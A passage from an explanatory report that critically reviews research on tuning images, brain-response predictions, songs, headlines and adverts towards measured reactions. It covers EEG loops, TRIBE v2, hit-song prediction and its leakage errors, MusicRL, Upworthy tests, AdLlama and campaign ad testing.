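Li and colleagues use a more ambitious version that makes new pictures with a diffusion model, the kind of software behind most AI image generators. They can't compute a gradient through a brain, so they fit a simple statistical model to the pictures tried so far and their scores, and follow that model's gradient instead. They also recombine and mutate the best pictures, much as in the monkey experiments.

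Because real-time EEG is slow and expensive, most of the work used surrogates for g. Li and colleagues tried nine, each built on an existing vision network and trained on recordings from ten people. The best surrogate's predictions had an average correlation of 0.337 with the real signal between 60 and 500 milliseconds after a picture appeared. EEG differs even when the same person sees the same picture twice, so even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1. The lower noise ceiling, a conservative estimate of the best achievable correlation, was 0.388. The surrogate captured most of what any model could predict, but this was only about 11% of the variation in the signal (0.337 squared).

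In simulations with surrogates for the ten people, the loop raised the average similarity to the target from 0.60 for random pictures to 0.74 after the first step and 0.85 at the best step. Picking the best step afterwards inflates the last figure a little, as it did with the charity's slogans. More importantly, the surrogate that guided the search also scored the result, and no person looked at the pictures, so we can't tell how much of the gain would appear in real brain activity.

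Li and colleagues also ran the loop on ten volunteers. Each memorised a target picture and then viewed ten rounds of generated images, with live EEG guiding which images came next. The volunteers rated how similar each image was to the target, and their ratings rose over the rounds. The similarity calculated from the EEG also correlated with the ratings, but that analysis included only six volunteers because Li and colleagues excluded the other four for poor recordings. The study materials give no numerical threshold for exclusion.

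This is a real achievement for such a noisy signal, but a modest demonstration of control over a mind. The target was the brain's response to a picture, and the system reached it by finding something that looked like that picture. Showing the person the original picture would also produce that response.

A second experiment, which aimed to make people feel better, came closer to influence. On a scale from 0 (sad) to 1 (happy), the average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60 over ten rounds. The loop used these ratings as feedback instead of EEG, so the experiment shows that software can learn which pictures people say they like by asking them. The participants also knew the study's goals, which may have raised their ratings.

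### A scanner made of software

d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, go further in replacing the brain. Their model, TRIBE v2, comes from Meta's research laboratory and predicts the fMRI response to almost any video, sound recording or text. Three existing networks first turn the frames, the soundtrack and the transcript into lists of numbers, twice for every second. A transformer, the type of network that language models use, then combines these lists over windows of 100 seconds. The output is a predicted level of activity, once per second, at 20,484 points on the surface of the brain and 8,802 voxels beneath it.

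According to the paper's table, Meta trained the model on 451.6 hours of scans from 25 people, who had spent long periods in scanners watching television series and short clips and listening to recorded stories. It used the other 666.1 hours, from 695 people, to test whether the model works on people it was not trained on. The Decoder, in *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts to images, sounds*, instead reported that Meta trained the model on the whole dataset of 1,117.7 hours from 720 people.

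The model can predict people's brain responses to a degree. In the best of the test datasets, where 176 people watched film clips in an unusually powerful scanner, its predictions correlated at nearly 0.4 with the group's average response. This was about twice the correlation between the median participant's own scan and that average. A single scan contains noise from heartbeats, head movements and the machine, whereas the model estimates the typical response without that noise. Its higher correlation therefore doesn't show that it can predict a particular person's brain activity. Its predictions for an individual did improve when d'Ascoli and colleagues adjusted it with at most an hour of that person's scans.

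Accuracy also rose by about the same amount each time the training data doubled, with no sign of levelling off. More data could therefore improve it further, but each additional gain of that size would require doubling the total scanner time.

The model also reproduced classic laboratory findings. When shown pictures of faces, places, bodies or written characters, it predicted extra activity in the areas known to respond most to each. Strawa (2026), in *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*, tested it for gaps with stimuli that the original evaluation had not covered. In a real brain, an object on the left of the visual field mainly activates the visual cortex on the right. TRIBE v2 predicted no such difference, as Strawa had expected, because the model averages its video features over the whole frame before using them. It also lacked the orderly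 map of pitches found in the real auditory cortex. It did better on motion. Of the 1% of points that responded most to moving dots, 22% lay in a motion area that covers only 0.42% of the cortex. This surrogate would be little use for deciding whether a product belongs on the left or the right of the screen, though its predictions might still reflect what is in the picture and whether it moves.

Meta released the model publicly under a non-commercial licence, and people soon tried it on advertising. *Ad Brain Scorer*, a public web tool, gives an advert seven scores with names such as "Emotional Engagement", "Memory Encoding" and "Reward & Motivation". For each score, it averages the predicted activity over the assigned brain regions, compares the result with the overall average and converts the comparison to a number between 0 and 1. According to the tool's description for advertisers, a higher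 memory score predicts whether people will remember an advert, but the description cites no test against recall, sharing or sales.

Most of the argument depends on the names given to the scores. The emotion score, for instance, draws on the insula, which is active when people feel moved, but also when they feel pain or disgust. Inferring a specific mental state from an active region is unreliable even with a real scan, and these scores are based on a predicted one.

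### Does the predicted activity forecast behaviour?

Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, tested the commercial hope directly. YouTube publishes a curve for many videos showing which parts viewers replay most. Sahu and Pandey ran the first 60 seconds of 48 videos through the model, including music, comedy, cooking and science, and reduced its output to one number per second:

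e(t) = √( average over all points v of P(t, v)² )

where P(t, v) is the predicted activity at point v in second t. A high value means that the model expects a strong response somewhere in the cortex, whatever the region. They then checked whether these peaks matched the replay peaks.

The result applies to TRIBE v2, although they describe the model as TRIBE, the first version, which won a 2025 competition. The weights they name are those of v2, and the 20,484 output points also match v2, since the first version predicted only 1,000 values.

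Viewers often replay openings, and the predicted response tends to start strong and then decline, so the two curves can match whatever the content. A simple correlation would therefore have been misleading. After removing the smooth trend over time from both curves, Sahu and Pandey found an average correlation of 0.058 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.15). The soundtrack's loudness correlated with replays about as well, at 0.040. Separate analyses of the visual, auditory and other networks found no reliable correlation either. The replay data were consistent enough that a good predictor could have reached about 0.9. The results make a true correlation above roughly 0.14 unlikely, though a smaller one remains possible.

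They also trained a second model to predict replay curves from the whole pattern of predicted brain activity, but it did no better than always guessing the average curve of the training videos. On videos it had not seen, its guesses correlated at 0.47 with the real curves, which seemed to be a much larger effect until guessing the average curve also scored 0.47. With a stricter correction for time, the second model's guesses matched a video's own curve no better than the curves of unrelated videos (0.14 against 0.15). A vendor who stopped at the first figure could have used it to sell a method that these checks gave no reason to buy.

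Sahu and Pandey attribute this to averaging. A model trained to predict many scans, they argue, learns the response that people and clips have in common and loses the details that make one moment in one video worth watching again. As evidence, they report a very faint sign of video-specific information in the visual features that go into TRIBE, though it was not statistically significant in the main comparison, and no sign of it in the brain activity that TRIBE predicts.

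Two things weaken this explanation. A replay curve is itself an average over many viewers, so a model of the average viewer does not seem obviously unsuited to predicting it. Sahu and Pandey also trained separate encoding models for four individuals and measured how closely the four predicted responses agreed from moment to moment. That agreement did not track replays either (−0.04). Four simple models are not a strong test, but the result suggests that averaging across people is not the whole problem. People also replay videos for reasons that have little to do with how stirring a moment is, such as missing a step in a recipe.

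Rodrigues (2026), in *Predicted Cortex Is Not a Domain-General Prior*, tested TRIBE v2 on a task that should suit it better, forecasting how well people would later recognise a short video. Some videos are reliably easier to remember than others, and earlier scanner studies had linked this to particular visual areas. Rodrigues made forecasts from the model's predicted brain activity and, as a control, from the output of its video network before that output was converted into predicted brain activity. If the control does as well, predicting brain activity adds nothing to the forecast.

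The two representations each won once. These are rank correlations between the forecasts and the measured memorability:

| Dataset | Clips | Predicted brain activity | Video features alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memento10k | 499 | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| VideoMem | 820 | 0.415 | 0.368 |

Before scoring anything, Rodrigues predicted that the brain features would win on Memento10k by at least 0.02, and reports that this hypothesis failed. The reversal between the datasets appears real, because it held in all ten ways of dividing the clips for training and testing. The results differed even more when a forecaster was trained on one dataset and tested on the other. Training on Memento10k and testing on VideoMem put the brain features ahead by 0.076, which alone might have suggested that simulated brain features generalise, but the opposite direction put them behind by 0.311.

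Both studies are limited because TRIBE v2 calculates its output from the video alone, so it cannot add information about the people who will watch the video. It can only rearrange what is already there, in a way shaped by earlier scans of other people watching other things. This evidently helps a little on VideoMem. A new scan of a real viewer, by contrast, contains that viewer's actual reaction.

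### Measured activity has a better record

Brain activity measured with real scanners does forecast some behaviour. Researchers usually scan a small group of people while they consider several items, average the activity for each item, and test whether it predicts how the items fare with the public. As Sahu and Pandey recount, Scholz and colleagues found in 2017 that activity in the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, regions involved in judging what something is worth, predicted which *New York Times* articles readers shared most. In the same year, Genevsky and colleagues reported that activity in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the ventral striatum, predicted which crowdfunding projects succeeded. Others had tried the same with songs. The scans can provide information beyond what the same people say when asked for their preferences.

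These studies are only partly comparable with the TRIBE v2 replay study, because they forecast which article or project would do well, while the replay study tested predictions of which second of a video people would return to. Sahu and Pandey also compared whole videos and found no link between predicted activity and views or likes, but all 48 videos were already popular, with between 80,000 and 9 billion views, so the sample included no unpopular ones. Their analysis also covered only the cortical surface, and the nucleus accumbens lies beneath it. Meta's paper reports predictions for eight regions below the cortex, with a third to a half of the accuracy achieved on the surface. An encoding model that predicted reward regions well might do better, which would be worth testing.

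Forecasting is also easier than tuning. Suppose the nucleus accumbens responds more to articles that go on to be widely shared. An editor could use that response to choose between ten finished articles. But if a generator wrote thousands of versions to maximise the response, it might produce teasing headlines that excite readers for a second and then annoy them. That would be the overfitting to a proxy that Sohl-Dickstein described.

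### Why driving a region is not changing a belief

The sentences "the bridge is safe" and "the bridge is unsafe" are about equally long and equally easy to read, so they probably produce similar amounts of activity in the language network, but they would lead a driver to opposite decisions. Total activity in a region mostly reflects how much work the region is doing, not what the reader concludes. The sentences that Tuckute and colleagues selected raised activity a great deal without giving anyone a reason to believe them.

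A finer measurement could in principle tell the two sentences apart. Every difference in belief presumably corresponds to some difference in the brain, so a pattern for "she thinks the bridge is safe" must exist in some form, but a persuader would have to find it. MindPilot needs y_target before it can start, and Li and colleagues could get one because they had the target picture and could record or predict the response to it. For a belief, the persuader would need a recording of that person already holding it. Someone else's recording might work if brains were similar enough in this respect, but none of these experiments has shown that for an opinion about a politician, let alone for the many memories and loyalties that support it.

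Even when there is a target brain response, matching it might not be enough to evoke the intended thought. Li and colleagues point out that quite different pictures can evoke similar EEG responses. An optimiser can select any of them, including one that matches the measured signal while the person thinks about something else.

Another obstacle is that these models predict only immediate responses. MindPilot's surrogates predict the brain's response in the first half second after a picture appears, and TRIBE v2 predicts blood flow while a film is running. A persuader needs an effect that lasts until the person buys or votes, after they have had time to think and perhaps talk to a friend. d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge that TRIBE v2 models the brain as a passive observer, not as something that produces behaviour.

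Brain activity could still be a useful objective where people will not or cannot report their reactions accurately, and the crowdfunding result suggests that such cases exist. But it should be compared with simpler measures. MindPilot made people report happier feelings by asking them how they felt, without using the EEG. A company that wants more purchases can count purchases, and one that wants a song to stick with listeners can count how often they replay it.

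## Songs: what makes them stick and whether it can be engineered

Replay counts are easy to collect, but they combine several effects a songwriter might want. People can like a song, remember it, get it stuck in their heads, or come to believe what its lyrics claim. One of these effects often occurs without the others. People can hate a jingle and still know every word of it, and many couples have danced at their weddings to "Every Breath You Take", whose lyrics describe a jealous man watching a woman who has left him. Anyone optimising a song has to choose which effect to measure, because a change that strengthens one may not affect another.

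### Expectation and pleasure

Listeners keep guessing what comes next in a piece of music, and some of the pleasure seems to depend on how the guesses turn out. Researchers describe this with two quantities. If a statistical model of music gives the next note x a probability P(x), then

surprise of x = −log₂ P(x)

uncertainty = −Σ P(x) · log₂ P(x), summed over all possible notes

Surprise measures how unlikely a note was. Uncertainty, measured before the note arrives, is the average surprise to expect. It is high when many notes are about equally likely.

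Suppose that at one point in a song, one note has a 90% chance of coming next and ten others have a 1% chance each. Uncertainty is low, at 0.8 bits. The likely note has a surprise of 0.15 bits, and each of the others 6.6 bits. In a less predictable passage, where the most likely note has a 30% chance and seven others have 10% each, uncertainty rises to 2.8 bits. The most likely note then has a surprise of 1.7 bits, and each of the others 3.3 bits.

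The brain-imaging study *Auditory and reward structures reflect the pleasure of musical expectancies* builds on an earlier finding by the same group that pleasure depends on both quantities together. Listeners tended to prefer melodies that overturned a confident prediction or confirmed an uncertain one. In the example, they would enjoy a 1% note in the clear passage and the 30% note in the vague one. In 2019 Vincent Cheung and colleagues reported the same pattern for chord sequences and linked it to activity in the auditory cortex, the amygdala and the hippocampus.

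The chord result may not hold up. Stefan Koelsch, a neuroscientist who worked on it, said in Scientific American's *Can Your Body’s Response to Music Predict Hit Songs* that he and his colleagues had since been unable to replicate it. If the pattern is real, at least for melodies, a composer can't make people like a tune just by adding surprise, because the right amount depends on how sure the listener was of what would come next. That depends on what the listener has heard before, so a chord that surprises a pop fan may bore a jazz pianist.

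### Tunes that come back uninvited

An earworm, which psychologists call *involuntary musical imagery*, is a tune that plays in the mind without an outside source. It is a mild case of content running in someone's head without their permission. *Sticky Tunes* (Williamson, Liikkanen and colleagues, 2014) reports that the vast majority of people get earworms. Most episodes aren't bothersome, though some cause distraction, anxiety or distress.

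*Dissecting an earworm* (Jakubowski, Finkel and colleagues, 2017) examined what earworms have in common. It used a survey in which 3,000 people had named their most recent and most frequent earworms. Of the songs they named, 1,558 had been in the UK charts. Lady Gaga's "Bad Romance" was named most often, with 33 mentions. Songs got more mentions if they had reached a higher position, stayed in the charts longer and left them more recently.

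To separate melody from fame, the researchers matched 100 songs that at least three people had named with 100 that nobody had, using chart record, artist and genre. They then computed 82 features of each melody, added its tempo, and trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to tell the two groups apart. Three features stood out:

- Earworms had a more common overall melodic shape than other tunes, judged against some 14,000 pop songs.
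- The steepness of their rises and falls, averaged between turning points, was less common.
- They were faster, at 124 beats per minute on average against 116.

A classifier using these three features was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 62.5% figure is probably too high, because Jakubowski and colleagues used all 200 tunes to pick the three features before testing the classifier on each tune in turn, training it on the others. With 83 features of pure noise, picking the best three this way could produce an apparent accuracy of around 60%. The real features overlap a good deal, which leaves less room for luck, but new tunes would be a fairer test. An earlier pilot with 58 songs had picked out longer notes and smaller steps in pitch, neither of which was among the three.

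Repetition is a more dependable method. As Jakubowski and colleagues recount, Byron and Fowles found in 2013 that people who heard an unfamiliar song six times were more likely to get it stuck in their heads than people who heard it twice. *The song that never ends*, a study of repeated exposure, points out that the effects of exposure and catchiness are hard to separate, because catchy songs may get more airtime. *Involuntary musical imagery as a component of ordinary music cognition*, a review of the field, describes research on the musical characteristics of earworms as still in its infancy. On this evidence, a record company that wants an earworm would do better to pay for airtime than to adjust the melody.

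Deliberate remembering follows somewhat different rules. Müllensiefen and Halpern played people new melodies once and tested their memory. People recognised a melody more readily if it used rare motifs and repeated them often. On an indirect test, which picks up traces of memory that people may not be aware of, rare motifs helped again but less repetition was better. In an online game called "Hooked", which timed how fast players recognised sections of songs, players did better with repetitive melodies, prominent vocals and conventional melodies. The results may differ because recognising a tune heard once isn't the same task as recognising a favourite, but songwriters can't draw consistent advice from them.

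### Forecasting hits

Someone optimising a song could use a reliable forecast of popularity in place of listeners' reactions. Attempts to make such forecasts are called "hit song science", and early work in the field shows how small samples can mislead. In 2011 Kopiez and Müllensiefen tried to predict which cover versions of songs from the Beatles album *Revolver* had succeeded. Two features of the melody separated the successes from the failures perfectly, but there were only 14 songs. A later study of 266 pop songs, on which Müllensiefen also worked, reached 52.6% accuracy. Scientific American reports that the data scientist Hoda Khalil and her colleagues analysed more than 600,000 songs and found no significant correlation between acoustic features and commercial popularity.

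Other researchers measure the listener instead of the song. In *Interactions Between the Nucleus Accumbens and Auditory Cortices Predict Music Reward Value*, Salimpoor, van den Bosch and colleagues (2013) found that activity in the striatum best predicted how much listeners valued music they were hearing for the first time. This was especially true of activity in the nucleus accumbens, the reward region that had helped to forecast crowdfunding.

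Berns and Moore (2011), in *A neural predictor of cultural popularity*, tested whether activity in the nucleus accumbens could forecast which songs other people would buy. In 2006 they downloaded 120 songs by little-known artists from MySpace. They played 15-second clips to adolescents in a scanner and got usable results from 27 of them. In 2010 they looked up the songs' sales and found figures for 87. Accumbens activity correlated with the logarithm of sales at 0.32, or 0.27 without one outlier. The adolescents' ratings did not significantly predict sales.

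A correlation of 0.32 accounts for about a tenth of the variation in (logarithmic) sales. When Berns and Moore defined a hit as 15,000 units sold, their model correctly classified 80% of the non-hits but only 30% of the hits, and they did not test it on further songs. The sales figures also included albums and compilations, so a weak song's figures could be raised by stronger songs on the same release. Discover's *What Makes a Song Commercially Successful* quotes the neuroeconomist Antonio Rangel as saying, "I would not invest in a company based on this." The result is still a real forecast, though a weak one, because the scans preceded nearly all the sales.

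### How 24 songs became 97% accuracy

Merritt, Gaffuri and Zak (2023), in *Accurately predicting hit songs using neurophysiology and machine learning*, claimed far better results. They had 33 people wear heart sensors while listening to 24 songs. A streaming service had chosen the songs and labelled 13 as hits, with more than 700,000 streams each, and 11 as flops. A commercial platform that Zak co-founded converted the heart data into "immersion", a score meant to combine attention and emotion, but the paper doesn't explain the conversion. PsyPost's *Scientists use AI and unconscious brain activity to identify hit songs* (2023) described the result in terms of the brain, though the sensors recorded only heart activity.

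Average immersion was 4.17 for hits and 4.10 for flops. A simple statistical model using two immersion measures classified 69% of the hits and 62% of the flops correctly. Merritt and colleagues then had software generate 10,000 synthetic observations with the same averages and correlations as the 24 real songs. They trained a set of machine-learning models on half of these, and the set classified 97.2% of the other half correctly.

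An extreme version of this procedure makes the mistake easier to see. Suppose we give each of the 24 songs a random number instead of a heart measurement, copy each song about 400 times, and randomly split the copies into training and test halves. Each half then has roughly 200 copies of every song. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels an item by looking up the most similar items in its training data, so for every test song it finds an exact copy with the right label. It scores 100%, although the random numbers have nothing to do with popularity.

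The software derived all the synthetic songs in the study from the same 24 originals, though they were not exact copies. A nearest-neighbour method had a weight of 0.98 in the combined model, so it almost entirely determined the model's predictions. Merritt and colleagues then tried the model on the real songs and it got 23 of the 24 right, but this was not an independent test either, because the training data came from those songs.

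Researchers at Princeton University reanalysed the data and called the results bogus. The error was data leakage, in which information from the test gets into the training. Once they had corrected it, accuracy was "little better than random", but with the synthetic data they could reach 100%. The mistake is common. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*.

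Even without leakage, 24 songs are too few to support such a precise figure. A single mistake changes the score by more than four percentage points. If a model had got 23 of 24 new songs right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy would run from about 79% to 99.9%. Generating more rows from the same 24 songs doesn't narrow that interval, because it adds no new songs.

The mix of songs was also unrealistic. More than half of the 24 were hits, whereas Merritt and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 4% of new songs become hits. The simple model correctly identified 69% of hits and 62% of flops. If it did the same with 1,000 new songs, 40 of them hits, it would pick about 28 of the hits along with 365 flops, so only 7% of its picks would succeed. Merritt and colleagues acknowledge that they had no outside songs to test and that their model might have overfitted.

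### The same songs before different audiences

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, give a reason to expect a limit to what better measurements could fix. They built a website where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them for free. In all, 14,341 people took part in two successive experiments.

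In each experiment, about 1,400 people saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were randomly divided among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, and also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. All the worlds started with the same songs, zero downloads and similar people, so each was an independent repeat of the same process.

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's success by its share m of all downloads in a world. Its unpredictability was the average difference in that share between pairs of worlds:

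u(i) = average over all pairs of worlds j, k of | m(i, j) − m(i, k) |

A song with 10% of the downloads in one world and 4% in another contributes a difference of 6 percentage points for that pair.

Seeing the download counts made success more unequal. In both experiments, popular songs took a larger share of downloads in all eight worlds than among the people who chose independently. Seeing the counts also made success less predictable, since a song's share differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Songs that did best among independent listeners never did very badly in the eight worlds, and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

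In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, the worlds listed them by number of downloads, and both effects were stronger. This comparison is weaker evidence than the one between the randomised groups, because the two experiments also recruited different audiences. The second was 74% female and the first 36%.

For someone tuning a song, the result can be put like this:

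m(i, j) = f( q(i) ) + ε(i, j)

Here q is the song's appeal to people who choose independently, f(q) is its average success at that level of appeal, and ε is the part that differs from world to world. A better melody raises q. But ε depends on who happens to come first and what they click, so no scan of the song or its listeners can predict it before release. The largest share of the variation in success that any such forecast could explain is

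Var( f(q) ) / ( Var( f(q) ) + Var( ε ) )

which is below 1 whenever people influence one another in this way. Tuning can improve a song's odds without guaranteeing a hit. A record company might get more from releasing many songs and promoting whichever ones take off early, and a website that decides which songs to list first has an advantage over any composer.

The experiment doesn't measure the ceiling in the real music business, where Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger because of marketing and media attention. Half the participants listened to no more than one song, so the counts probably worked partly by steering people towards songs to try. The ceiling also applies only to a song's success in a market, not to how much it could affect one person listening alone.

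### Generators trained on listeners' choices

*MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024) tuned the music itself, starting from MusicLM, a Google model that turns a written description such as "upbeat workout music" into audio. Google had put MusicLM on a public website, where each request produced two 20-second clips and users could award a trophy to the one they preferred. This yielded 300,000 comparisons after filtering.

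From these, Cideron and colleagues trained a surrogate, which they call a reward model, to give each clip a score r. The difference between two scores determines the predicted choice:

P(user prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−( r(A) − r(B) ))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 0.4 means about 60%. They then adjusted MusicLM by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates clips, receives their scores and shifts towards choices that score well. Roughly, the training raises

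(1 − α) × expected score − α × departure from the original model

The penalty, whose weight is α, discourages the generator from drifting into strange sounds that the surrogate happens to overrate.

The surrogate picked the clip the user preferred in only 60% of 15,000 comparisons kept out of its training. Team members who judged 156 pairs themselves also agreed with the users only 60% of the time, whereas people comparing text summaries agree in 73 to 77% of cases. If the team members were typical listeners, even perfect knowledge of which clip most people prefer would predict a user's choice at most 72% of the time. The rest depends on individual taste, so predicting it would take data on the individual.

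Tuning against this mediocre surrogate still worked. Excluding ties, human raters preferred the tuned model's music to the original's 74% of the time. This is good evidence for the weak claim, but it reveals less about taste, because another version, tuned without the users' choices to automatic scores for sound quality and fit to the description, beat the original 83% of the time. Listeners evidently wanted, in part, cleaner sound and the kind of music they had asked for. A model combining both methods beat each alternative in more than 62% of comparisons. *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (2025) stresses that quality and fit explain only part of people's preferences, so automatic scores cannot replace listeners. The objective was also narrow, because choosing one of two short clips does not show whether the listener would want to hear the piece again next week.

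MusicRL learned from a fixed collection of choices. Streaming services already come closer to a closed loop, though they select existing songs. Spotify, for example, sends each subscriber a weekly playlist of 30 tracks based on past listening. In a small 2019 study, Stefan Ehrlich and colleagues closed the loop with brain signals, using software that continuously generated music from the emotional state it inferred from a listener's EEG. The five participants could change the music deliberately, for instance by recalling memories. This was closer to playing an instrument than to being manipulated, but a designer could use the same equipment to push listeners towards a chosen mood.

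AI-generated songs do not yet have an audience to match their number. The streaming service Deezer reported in late 2025 that about a third of the tracks it received each day were entirely AI-generated, but such tracks made up only about 0.5% of streams. It judged up to 70% of those streams fraudulent.

### Messages set to music

Trophies, streams and sales don't measure whether anyone believes the lyrics. The evidence that music can influence even a trivial choice is mixed. In 1982 the marketing researcher Gerald Gorn showed students a picture of a coloured pen while playing music, then let them choose a pen to keep. 79% took the advertised colour when they liked the music, compared with 30% when they disliked it. Kellaris and Cox failed to reproduce the effect in 1989 and suspected that Gorn's students had guessed the purpose of the experiment.

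Rhyme, which most songs use, can make a statement seem truer. In 2000 Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh found that people rated unfamiliar rhyming sayings, such as "woes unite foes", as more accurate than versions without the rhyme, such as "woes unite enemies". Simply telling people to separate the wording from the claim weakened the effect.

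## Memes, headlines and adverts tuned to clicks and shares

A website's operator can see within seconds whether a visitor clicked on a headline, while a record company may wait months to learn whether a song has sold. The click data is free to collect, and most visitors don't know they are providing it, so clicks and shares are the natural objectives for anyone tuning content on a large scale. Companies and campaigns have run many thousands of experiments to find out which content gets more of them, and some have opened their records to researchers.

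### A/B tests and bandits

The basic tool is the A/B test, a randomised experiment on visitors:

1. An editor writes two versions of a headline, A and B.
2. The website picks one of them at random for each visitor.
3. It counts clicks until each version has had a number of views that the editor fixed in advance.
4. If the click rates differ by more than chance would plausibly produce, the editor keeps the better version.

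Random assignment makes the two audiences alike, so a real difference in clicks must come from the headlines. The editor fixes the number of views in advance because anyone who checks every hour and stops as soon as one headline is ahead will often pick one that was ahead only by chance.

While the test runs, half the visitors see the worse headline. A multi-armed bandit reduces this waste by shifting traffic towards the versions that are doing best. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown odds. One popular method, Thompson sampling, works as follows:

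1. For each version, the program keeps a range of plausible click rates, which is wide at first.
2. When a visitor arrives, it draws one rate at random from each version's range.
3. It shows the visitor the version with the highest draw.
4. It records whether the visitor clicked and updates that version's range.

Suppose A has had 20 clicks from 1,000 views and B has had 30 from 1,000. B usually gets the higher draw, but the ranges overlap, so about one visitor in twelve still sees A. Those views let A recover if its low count was only bad luck, but if A is worse, its share of the traffic shrinks towards zero. Once the headlines are entered, the loop needs no human decision. The method works best when responses arrive quickly, and it collects little data on the losing versions.

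### What a measurement costs

A standard rule of thumb gives the number of people needed for each version:

n ≈ 16 × variance / difference²

The number 16 comes from two conventions. The test should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time when there is no difference, and detect a real difference of the stated size 80% of the time.

For clicks, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the click rate. Distinguishing click rates of 2.0% and 2.4% takes 16 × 0.022 × 0.978 / 0.004², or about 21,500 views per version. For attitudes on a scale from 0 to 100, a typical standard deviation is 20 points. Distinguishing two messages whose effects differ by 1 point takes 16 × 20² / 1², or 6,400 people per message.

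The attitude test needs fewer people, but each of them costs far more. A site with a million views a day gets the 43,000 views it needs from about an hour of ordinary traffic. For the attitude test, someone has to recruit 12,800 people, show them a message and get them to answer questions. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) gives a price of $2.50 per person for testing campaign adverts. At that price, the attitude test would cost $32,000, and detecting a difference half as large would cost four times as much.

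Researchers can reduce the number of people they need by also asking for people's views beforehand. If the answers before and after correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first answer cuts the 6,400 to about 2,300. But a persuader who wants a lasting change has to survey the same people again weeks later, and some of them will have lost interest.

Purchases can be even harder to optimise for than attitudes. If one in 50 people who click goes on to buy, click rates of 2.0% and 2.4% become purchase rates of 0.040% and 0.048%, and telling those apart takes about 1.1 million views per version. Most people who tune content therefore optimise for clicks and hope that purchases or beliefs will follow.

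### Upworthy's headlines

The website Upworthy, founded in 2012, built its business on such tests. Its editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story, and the site tried the most promising ones on randomly chosen visitors. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments, with 53,699 headlines and more than 205 million views. The average click rate was 1.39%.

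Wording could make a large difference to how many people clicked. For one story, 0.92% of viewers clicked on a headline that asked them to imagine being raped at work and having their boss try to silence them, while 0.21% clicked on one that asked them to give twelve minutes to "our troops". Most differences were smaller. For example, click rates for four headlines on a cannabis story ranged from 0.58% to 0.94%.

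Many of Upworthy's winning headlines may have won by chance. The average headline had about 3,800 views. By the rule of thumb, a test of that size reliably detects only differences of at least about 0.76 percentage points, which is more than half the average click rate. The gap between the best and worst cannabis headlines would be well below that.

Pooling thousands of tests can reveal much smaller effects than a single test can. Robertson and colleagues found that each extra negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate of an average-length headline by 2.3%, while each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so one negative word would raise a click rate of 1.39% to about 1.42%. A single test would need about 2.1 million views per version to detect that difference. The site randomised whole headlines, not individual words, so headlines containing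 "awful" may also have differed in other ways, although the analysis adjusted for length and complexity.

Click rates also fell over the life of the site. Robertson and colleagues take this to mean that Upworthy's style worked best while it was new. The decline is consistent with readers learning to recognise and resist the trick, but it doesn't prove that they did, because the audience may also have changed.

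### Adverts written by a model trained on clicks

At Upworthy, people wrote the headlines and software helped to choose between them. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to do the writing. Facebook offers advertisers a tool that takes their text, for instance an invitation to visit a bookshop, and suggests variations. Advertisers can choose up to five versions, and Facebook's delivery system then favours the ones that perform best. The model behind the tool had originally learned by imitating curated examples. Its successor, AdLlama, learned from clicks:

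1. Meta, which owns Facebook, gathered past adverts in which the advertiser had varied only the text and kept the picture, title and target audience the same.
2. It paired these versions up and marked the one with the higher click rate as the winner.
3. It trained a reward model on the pairs to give any text a score, much as MusicRL's developers did with pairs of music clips.
4. It adjusted the language model by reinforcement learning to raise that score, with the same kind of penalty as in MusicRL for drifting from the original model.

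Meta added a second penalty, for length, because the model otherwise tended to write adverts that were too long.

For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or the imitating model. AdLlama raised the click rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%, or about two extra clicks per thousand views. The relative gain was 6.7% (p = 0.03), but the reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from less than 1% to about 13%.

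This is good evidence for the weak claim, because the adverts were real and the comparison was with a competent model. But advertisers who had AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, so some of the gain may come from the delivery system having more versions to choose from rather than from better writing. Jiang and colleagues, all current or former Meta employees, acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. They trained the model in a single round on old data, and suggest repeatedly training it on the results of its own adverts.

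### Campaigns that test before they spend

A political campaign can't count votes until it is too late to change its adverts, so it has to pay for surveys. Hewitt and colleagues got access to the complete archive of one testing company, Swayable, for the American elections of 2018 and 2020. The archive covers 617 adverts by 51 Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns, tested on more than 500,000 people. Because the campaigns could not withhold disappointing results, the averages should not suffer from cherry-picking. The effects are in percentage points of vote choice, measured straight after viewing:

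| Elections | Average effect of one advert | Standard deviation of true effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The 1.4 is the corrected figure from *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*; the article's text had 1.5.

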